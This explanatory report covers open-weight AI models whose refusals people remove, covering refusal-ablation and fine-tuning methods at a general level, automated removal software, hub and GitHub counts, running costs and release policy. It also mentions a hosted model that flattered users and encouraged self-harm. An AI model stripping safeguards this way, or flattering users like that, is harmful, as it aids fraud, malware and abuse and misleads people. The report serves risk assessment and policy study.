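# Releasing open-weight AI models when copies without refusals circulate on public hubs

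## Open weights, refusals and what it means to remove them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most are trained to refuse requests that the developer considers harmful, such as requests for instructions to make explosives. People who download a model can remove these refusals and publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of text models altered in this way in the thousands. The developer cannot prevent or reverse this, so anyone who publishes the weights of a capable model is in practice also deciding that a version without refusals will be available.

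Developers still have good reasons to publish open weights. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Open weights let people without that kind of money study these models and build on them. A clinic can run a model on its own machines and keep its patient records there. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that security teams can use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in their own systems without depending on a few providers.

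The benefits and risks of open weights come from the same properties. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five that set open weights apart: wider access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw access and no way to monitor use. Users want the first three, but a developer cannot provide them by publishing weights without losing the ability to withdraw access and monitor use.

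### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. In pre-training, the main training run, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The run for gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours of chip time, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting model has learned a great deal of chemistry, biology and programming, including material that could help someone do harm.

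Refusals come later, in a shorter stage called post-training. In one common technique, people rate the model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers rated highly. Developers also write requests meant to draw out harmful answers and train the model to decline them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe this as training models to resist misuse even when they have potentially dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, so a chatbot that declines a question about explosives may well have learned much of the answer.

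Refusals are imperfect even when nobody has modified the weights. Some users get harmful answers by phrasing a request as a poem, WXXI News reports, while others complain that a chatbot has refused a harmless request. In tests described in the 2025 update, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

Three more terms come up whenever people discuss published models:

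- A **checkpoint** is one saved set of a model's weights. A release consists of one or more checkpoints, which are ordinary computer files that anyone can copy.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts them better.
- **Quantization** means storing the weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

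OpenAI quantized most of the larger gpt-oss model's weights to 4.25 bits each, which reduced the checkpoint to 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single high-end chip. At 16 bits per weight, it would be more than three times as large. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

### Open weights, open source and hosted access

The term "open source", which news reports often use for these models, is misleading. Open-source software comes with source code that a programmer can read, check and rebuild, under a licence that places few limits on its use. A programmer cannot read a file of weights in the same way. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with Llama. A few release more, such as the BigScience project, which published data and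 code along with the weights of its model BLOOM, though BLOOM's licence also restricts some uses.

Whether a developer releases the training data along with the weights makes little difference to someone worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. It matters more to someone who wants to check a model before relying on it, because without the data it is hard for an outsider to establish what the model learned or whether somebody tampered with it.

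The main alternative to open weights is hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind ChatGPT work this way. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Companies host open-weight models too, and can add any protections they like to their own service, but a user who dislikes those protections can download the same model and run it without them.

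Most people get open weights from a model hub, a public website where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. A hub hosts the developer's original checkpoint alongside fine-tuned, quantized and otherwise altered versions that other users uploaded.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system (ChatGPT), which adds an interface, web access and programs that screen content. Some of a commercial chatbot's protections are in the model's weights and the rest are in other parts of the system, so people who download a model get only the protections in its weights.

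| Safeguard | Where it sits | With hosted access | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge: the developer kept hazardous material out of the training data | Inside the weights | Works | Still works, unless the user trains the knowledge in or supplies it in documents |
| Refusals | Inside the weights | Work, imperfectly | Arrive with the file, but the user can suppress them |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | Around the model | The provider runs them | Absent unless the user installs them |
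| Monitoring for misuse | Around the model | The provider can watch the traffic | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks, usage limits, account bans | Around the model | The provider enforces them | There is no account to check or ban |

Leaving out the last three takes no skill. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a downloader can choose not to install it. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release but also trivial for the user to disable.

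People who want safeguards therefore have to add them themselves. OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss model card that some businesses would need to add safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. Microsoft and NVIDIA give companies similar advice in a joint paper. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and the paper describes the provider's own safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable". A careful bank can rebuild most of the missing safeguards, but someone using the model for fraud has no reason to do so.

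The two remaining safeguards are inside the weights, and filtering the training data is more durable than training the model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Some developers filter their training data for this reason. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, chiefly to keep out hazardous biological knowledge.

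### What removing refusals changes

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal in chat models to a small, identifiable part of their internal activity, which is why people can suppress it without further training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found a more complicated structure, with a shared core and parts specific to the type of request.

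A refusal-ablated checkpoint is one whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals. Hub users often label these checkpoints "abliterated". "Uncensored model" is a broader term for any model that people have altered, by fine-tuning or any other method, so that it rarely refuses.

Neither label implies that the model has gained knowledge or skill, since removing refusals only makes it respond to requests it would have refused. If the original could not write working attack code, the altered copy will attempt the task more readily and still fail. The danger of an altered copy therefore depends mostly on the abilities of the original. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so the same alteration matters more with each generation.

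In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI distinguishes attackers who fine-tune a model to get past its refusals from attackers who optimise it directly for harm. With specialised data and enough computing power, the second kind of attacker may be able to teach a model things it did not know. This requires far more from the attacker than removing refusals does, so anyone judging a release needs to consider the two separately.

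Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues say that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode them, and Help Net Security lists merging two models and compressing a model among other causes. Performance on ordinary tasks may not drop, so a company can weaken its model's refusals without noticing.

### Why publication cannot be undone

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. They were offline by that night, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but had no technical difficulty carrying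 it out.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted them a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. The deletion did not take the model out of circulation, because several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported.

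A hub can delete the copies it hosts. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a determined person can find the model elsewhere or may already have saved it.

The developer also cannot force users to update an open-weight model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that a new version of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot roll back. OpenAI can publish a corrected checkpoint, but it will help only users who install it, and those who like the flaw will keep the old one.

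The developer also can't see how people use the model once it runs on private machines. A hosted provider can notice a suspicious pattern of requests and trace it to an account, but the developer of an open model has only indirect evidence, such as altered versions on public hubs or abuse of comparable hosted models. If few reports link an open model to harm, that may therefore mean that little harm occurred or that nobody could see it.

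In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that in 2020 it had offered GPT-3 only through hosted access, partly because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses. It still published gpt-oss in 2025, so even a company that took irreversibility seriously did not treat it as ruling out an open release. Permanence also benefits users. A hospital that has saved an open-weight model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening.

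### The decisions a release involves

A developer cannot correct a release after uploading it, so it has to make its decisions beforehand, starting with what to test. Ordinary testing can miss abilities that refusals conceal, so the developer needs a worst-case test, which measures what the model can do after its refusals are removed or after someone has trained it for misuse. The result means little unless it is compared with what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The risk that a release adds to that baseline is called marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can be small for each release and still add up over many of them.

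A downloaded model does not include the developer's filters or account bans, so the developer has to assess the tamper resistance of the remaining protections, meaning how well they survive later changes to the weights. The result affects the choice between publishing the weights in full, giving them only to approved users, starting with hosted access and publishing later, and keeping them private. A developer in doubt has some reason to wait, since it cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

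After a model is published, hub operators have to decide which altered copies to carry. Their rules may need to distinguish a producer, who removes a model's refusals, from a redistributor, who repackages the result (by quantizing it, for example) without changing its behaviour. Governments have to decide what to require of developers and hubs. A legal duty to test a model is of little use unless it applies before release. A duty to take copies down can apply later, but it will not remove copies that people have already saved.

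## How modified copies spread across model hubs, and how many there are

Most modified copies of open-weight models are on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy it in September 2026 (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Each model has its own repository, a folder with a web page where the uploader keeps the weights and usually a description called a model card.

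Most repositories get very little use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public models, of which 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A count of modified copies therefore probably includes many that almost nobody has used.

Users also routinely publish altered copies on the hub. Constellation Research quotes a figure of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into one popular compressed format. Copies without refusals spread through the same accounts, file formats and software as other altered copies.

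### From the developer's upload to an application

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, describes how one modified copy reached a public hub. Mistral AI, a French developer, published a model with 24 billion weights. A commercial AI service then paid a well-known producer of modified models to make a version without refusals. The service reported that this version refused only 2.2% of the requests in its test. The modified version was uploaded to Hugging Face in a separate repository from Mistral AI's.

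Redistributors then downloaded the altered model, compressed it by quantization and uploaded the results under their own accounts, which added 73 repositories. There are so many because different programs and computers need different file formats.

Compressing a model whose refusals have been removed does not restore them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models and their use in crime, tested 12 compressed copies. They answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the uncompressed models they were made from.

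Many altered models are then copied to the registry of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A user can download and start a model from the registry with a single command. A copy there stays available even if the producer deletes the original upload from Hugging Face.

In the last step, a programmer builds an application, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, that sends its requests to the altered model, and often publishes the code on GitHub. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either the commissioned model or the service's programming interface. They included security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on criminal forums. The service also sells hosted access to uncensored models.

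Each step requires less technical knowledge than the one before. A producer has to alter the weights, though software now automates much of that work. Someone who uses the finished application may not know which model it runs on. Of the applications that 10a Labs collected, 110 mentioned Telegram, a messaging service where users can write to a bot. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play website that renamed its models, which hid their origin from customers.

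Information about a model also gets lost as people modify and republish it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. Over successive versions, licences tended to become more permissive, while model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. A developer's conditions of use may therefore be missing from the page where somebody finds an altered copy. Researchers also have less information about how a copy was made, and nearly all published counts depend on that information.

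People also alter models that others have already altered, so a copy can be more steps removed from the original than in the Mistral case. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of five years of Hugging Face download records, found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been altered two or more times.

### How 10a Labs counted the copies

10a Labs wanted to count models on Hugging Face whose producers had deliberately removed safeguards, covering repositories that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers searched for 55 terms that uploaders use for such models, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for producing many of them. This gave them 17,727 candidates.

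A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then sorted the candidates. It rejected about 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories:

- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies
- 547 merges, which combine the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model
- 178 datasets that 10a Labs classed as malicious

Each original has about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of them, or more than nine each. All other producers' models together average about 1.9.

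Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61% had published a single model and only 24% also repackaged models. It found at least 1,011 redistributors, but three made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905, using a partly automated process and a public page where anyone can request a compressed model. Uncensored models were a small part of the third-largest redistributor's catalogue of more than 26,000. The person behind that account claims to belong to the largest redistributor's team, so the three may not be independent. The second-largest account and its 936 copies have since disappeared from the hub, so the 52% figure applies to early March 2026.

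10a Labs concludes that redistributors do more than producers to keep altered models available. It argues that a model nobody has compressed and copied is, in practice, not available to application developers at scale. An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), suggests otherwise. Of the 8,608 repositories in the study, those with signs of compression made up 47.5% but received only 10.1% of the downloads.

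That 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated repositories without a clear label as uncompressed. The account with the most downloads in the study, at 21.5% of the total, is the same one that 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. The 10.1% and 21.5% figures are hard to reconcile unless many compressed copies were misclassified. The evidence supports the narrower point that a few accounts publish a large share of the copies, but it is weaker on how much people depend on them.

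The originals come mainly from a few popular model families. Western developers made the original model for 57% of the repositories, most often Meta's Llama, and Chinese developers made it for 38%, most often Alibaba's Qwen. Copies of Chinese models rose from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed close to half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, since the people making the copies do not seem to prefer Chinese models as such. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which suit laptops and ordinary graphics cards, make up 41% of the repositories. A developer with a popular small model can therefore expect more altered copies than one with a very large model, but the number of copies does not show how dangerous each one is.

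The study has serious limits. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its precision (the share of kept repositories that are relevant) is unknown. The search's recall (the share of all relevant repositories that it found) is also unknown. A fifth of the originals had no sign in their descriptions of how the producer had altered them. The study also leaves out private repositories, direct downloads and the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee.

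Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the 11,598 uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them, about a third. ModelScope had 1,670 and OpenCSG had 2,473. Because they searched only for models they had already found on Hugging Face, they did not count any that exist solely on Chinese hubs.

### What people build with uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 44,705 candidate projects. After sorting, it kept 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while security tools and document-processing software made up 16% each.

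10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That label covered tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, and content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include erotic fiction. It classed the remaining 75% as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications. Only nine projects in the collection were dedicated malware generators.

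Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 applications that ran on uncensored models. They judged most of these benign in purpose and 14, about 6%, malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. The two studies differ in date, search method and definition, so part of the gap may be real change. Neither percentage measures how many users do harm, because people can also use a tool for testing a company's defences to break into computer systems, and they can ask an ordinary chatbot program for anything.

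Most of these projects are also small. The 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of seven each. Users star projects they like or want to find again. Stars do not measure use, but such a low average makes it unlikely that most of the projects have a large following.

The number of new applications built on modified models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama. In their instructions, 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The rise began in mid-2025, some months before automation sharply increased the supply of modified models, so supply alone cannot explain it. Easier installation through Ollama is a plausible cause, but applications built on unmodified models may also have multiplied in the same months.

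GitHub shows only applications whose code is public. Lin and colleagues also searched online directories for websites advertising uncensored services, and confirmed that 52 used uncensored models. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, and ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three criminal forums. Some advertised finished services, and in others experienced users explained how to build one. These searches show that criminals are interested in such models, but they cannot show how often the models enabled crimes that would otherwise have failed.

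### Why the published counts differ

News reports give other totals. An NPR story carried by WXXI News put the number of refusal-ablated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models with at least one of three common tags for missing safeguards. The Insider (2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that more than 3,500 models had been made with one refusal-removal tool, according to the tool's developer.

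| Source | Date of the data | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Text models without safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match a list of keywords |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
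| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as refusal-ablated |
| The Insider | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with one tool, by its developer's count |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags |

The rows of the table cover different things, even where their totals are close, as with those from Lin and colleagues and from 10a Labs. Many of the same repositories probably also appear in several rows, so the totals can't be read from top to bottom as a trend.

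### One model, many repositories

NPR's figure of over 6,000 refusal-ablated models is larger than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found two months earlier, even though the 10a Labs count covered every method of removing safeguards. This is probably because the hub's listing includes compressed copies. One altered model can easily lead to ten entries, nine of them uploaded by other people. 10a Labs warns that its own counts are of repositories, not unique sets of weights.

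Compressed copies also make up about three-quarters of the other large count, or 8,647 of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found. Counting repositories can also undercount models, because one repository can contain several versions of a model. Sokhansanj counted each repository as one model and judged that this made little difference to the results.

The number of labeled uploads grew from about 600 to over 6,000 partly because people altered more models after the process was automated. But redistributors also add copies of each new model, and uploaders may have become more likely to use the label, so the number of altered models may not have grown tenfold.

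Counts of ordinary models also depend on the counting method, so two totals are comparable only if they were counted in the same way. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's own total in August was over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), about twice the figure in Hugging Face's August report.

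### Original models without safeguards

The most downloaded model in the study by Lin and colleagues is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 19,975,745 downloads. It is an original base model, which its developer published after pre-training and before any training as a chat assistant, and it had no moderation mechanisms to remove.

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, whether or not anyone has altered it. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in their study are original releases from Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI. These seven had 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the total of about 179 million implied by the study's average of 15,461 downloads per model.

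This broad definition suits the study's subject, because criminals can use a model that never had safeguards. The makers of WormGPT advertised it as running on GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's original models. But the definition makes the total a poor measure of how many people remove refusals from models that have them.

Lin and colleagues identified 548 models as refusal-ablated, less than 5% of their total. Another 1,620 were trained or fine-tuned on data without refusals or with harmful content, and 744 were made by merging models. The researchers counted compressed copies of refusal-ablated models in a separate category, so 548 is closer to a count of the originals before compression. The balance seems to have changed since then, as a research consortium cited by WXXI News says refusal-ablated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered by other methods.

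The refusal-ablated and fine-tuned copies are the relevant comparison for a developer about to publish a model with refusals, because they show what people do to such models. An official who wants to know what criminals can already get should also include the original models without safeguards.

### Labels and test results

Most counts depend on what uploaders write about their models. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which can describe a model fine-tuned to tell adventure stories. Lin and colleagues used software that also takes into account which models and datasets a model came from, but it misclassified one of Meta's small Llama models as uncensored, apparently because the model card warned of unpredictable answers. Uncensored models that were missed are harder to find than models wrongly included, because a model with a bland name and an empty card may not turn up in any search.

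Testing thousands of models would take too long, so researchers test a sample. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 modified and 5 unmodified models. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its decisions on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of 300 cases.

In the published article, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. 10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models because it cites the September 2025 preprint. In the harmful instructions category, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

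The averages depend on a few models. One of the five unmodified models, a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, complied with 39% of the requests, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. Without it, the unmodified average would be about 14%. Sokhansanj chose the modified models to represent different families and favored large and recent models, so their 80% average may not hold for all 8,608 repositories.

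Lin and colleagues got similar results with 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models they tested responded without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The gap was wider between refusal-ablated models (68%) and the versions they were made from (13%).

Based on the two tests, it is reasonable to assume that a model labelled uncensored will usually answer more harmful requests than an ordinary one. The tests also show that many such models still refuse some requests. Neither test established whether a criminal could have used the answers, which is what worst-case tests measure.

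### Downloads and users

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for almost a tenth of them. A single unmodified Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. According to The Insider, the developer of the removal tool in the Financial Times report said models made with it had been downloaded more than 13 million times.

None of these numbers is a count of people. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, and a curious person may download ten models and delete nine. Programs also download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a widely used software project whose automatic tests repeatedly download an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

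The study corrected for this by using internal Hugging Face records that count at most one download per user per model per day. It also excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years. In the uncorrected figures that The AI Wire reports, a single small model for comparing texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Automatic traffic can therefore badly inflate public download figures, which researchers of uncensored models rely on.

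Download statistics also change as people repeat them. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads in the study, but the article's abstract attributes that share to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts. 10a Labs then cites the study as showing that the top 5% of producers made 60% of the models. Hugging Face writes that the 200 most downloaded models receive 49.6% of all downloads on its hub. That number seems to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, where it is the share for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week.

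Download counts can also understate use. Hugging Face does not record copies that people share privately or get from another registry such as Ollama, and one download can serve many people. The role-play website that renamed its models had more than 14,000 active users, according to Lin and colleagues, and its operator needed to download each model only once.

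## Why copies without refusals appear quickly and cost little

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required understanding how language models work internally and writing code to edit them. Then a programmer published free software that automated the job. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs study, found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the software came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

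The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. These seem to be running totals, which can only rise, but new producers also appeared faster after the release, averaging about 92 a month compared with about 29 before it. About half of the people who used the new software published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

Automation probably does not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to the software, which leaves roughly 155 a month not attributed to it, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of the 155 may also have come from the software, since many uploaders do not say how they altered a model. The earlier average also does not show whether the number was already growing before the software appeared.

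### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times used the software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Its report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes tests of altered models that the paper ran with Alice, an AI security company. The altered Llama answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

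The test is good evidence that a person without specialist training can now remove a model's refusals quickly. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the article does not say whether the answers were accurate or went beyond what a search engine would have found. Google did not dispute the result. It called refusal removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models before launch. Meta declined to comment.

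The software is also easy to find on GitHub. The company told the newspaper that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it considers such code valuable for education and security work.

The software's developer told the Financial Times that a version of Google's Gemma 4 without safeguards was ready 90 minutes after the model's release. Anyone releasing a popular model of moderate size can therefore expect an altered copy the same day.

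### What it costs to alter a model and to run it

Altering a model is cheap because the developer has already paid for pre-training, the expensive part, and the producer only adjusts the existing weights. The cost was already low in 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics card and less than $200 to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight Meta model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The newer software mainly reduced the skill and time required.

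Running the altered copy can cost much more than making it, depending on the model's size. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 3.5 GB after quantization to 4 bits. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 TB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits.

Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 falls between these two. It has 753 billion weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Using only 40 billion of them for each fragment of text makes it faster, but the computer still has to store them all because the next fragment may need different ones.

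| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a computer with plenty of memory |
| 753 billion (GLM-5.3) | 1.5 TB | 377 GB | An expensive workstation, slowly, or a rented server |
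| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

These figures cover only the weights. The computer needs more memory for the conversation itself, especially a long one.

The head of Alice told WXXI News that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now run the removal software. This is plausible for the smallest models in the table. The Financial Times test of Llama 3.3 does not prove that an ordinary laptop can handle the standard version, which has 70 billion weights, because the article does not identify the computer or the version used.

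At the other end of the table, a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits would need at least 16 top gaming cards, each with 32 GB of memory. Each card cost just under $2,500 in 2025, so the cards alone would cost about $40,000. Some people and many companies could pay that, but most people who want a frontier-sized copy (one as large as the leading open-weight models) will have to rent computers or pay someone else to run it.

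Hardware limits mostly delay home users rather than stop them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The models in its comparison had at most about 33 billion weights. Epoch AI added that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

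People who can rent enough hardware have a shorter wait. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the most capable open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The two estimates use different measures, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much delay the hardware requirement adds. Still, it suggests that an official worried about a dangerous ability in today's largest open-weight model should expect a model with a similar ability to run on home computers later.

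Renting also leaves more traces. A cloud customer usually needs an account and a means of payment, whereas a person with a copy on a laptop deals with nobody after the download. But the cloud company may not know which model the customer is running or what the customer asks it.

### Ready-made copies, easy installation and licences

Most users don't need the software that removes refusals, because they can install a ready-made compressed copy with a single command. Ease of installation seems to affect which models people use more than the number of models available does. 10a Labs found that 30% of the applications it identified on GitHub use one family of uncensored models, which it attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's default registry. Redistributors had copied a rival producer's models far more often than average, but only 109 applications used them, though these included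 some of the most popular applications.

Many developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and DeepSeek with R1, use standard permissive licences that let anyone change a model and republish it. Removing the refusals from such a model and uploading the result usually doesn't break the licence, so the developer has no obvious grounds for demanding that the copy be taken down.

A more restrictive licence gives the developer some leverage. Meta sent a legal notice in 2026 to the project behind the removal software, and the project withdrew the altered Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to the technology site AI-Radar. The notice did not cover copies that other people had made. Legal scholars also doubt that courts would enforce many of the conditions developers attach to their models.

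Llama's restrictive licence has not stopped people from altering it. Of the altered models in the 10a Labs study that came from an identifiable Western family, 52% were based on Llama and 17% on Google's Gemma. Llama's popularity probably mattered more than its licence. There might have been more altered copies if Meta had used a permissive licence, but the figures give little reason to think that stricter terms would prevent them.

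### Paid access for people without the hardware

Some companies run uncensored models on their own computers and charge for access. The service that commissioned an altered Mistral model, for example, offers 144 models through one programming interface, including both well-known commercial models and uncensored ones. 10a Labs found that the service charged $0.20 per million tokens of input for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for role-play. A token is a short fragment of text, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

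Frontier-sized models are now available in the same way. In September 2026 a startup in Palo Alto began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* puts this a month after the original model's release. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, customers can use it through a web browser or a programming interface. They do not need a server or any knowledge of how the model was altered.

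A hosted service can still have safeguards around the model, unlike a downloaded copy. The startup told Gizmodo that its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers tools for adding their own restrictions. But SC Media reports that at launch it had no robust way to verify who its customers were. The startup could have kept attackers out more effectively than the developer of a downloadable model can, but it had not yet built the means to do so.

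### How much ability a model loses

The evidence suggests that removing refusals can seriously damage a model but seldom does, at least in models of moderate size, so altered copies usually remain useful to criminals and to everyone else. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points across 42 altered models, with a few much larger losses on individual tests.

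Young also found that refusals were not consistently harder to remove from newer models than from their predecessors. For two of the newer models, copies that were already public refused far less often than the ones made for the study, and lost only a little ability.

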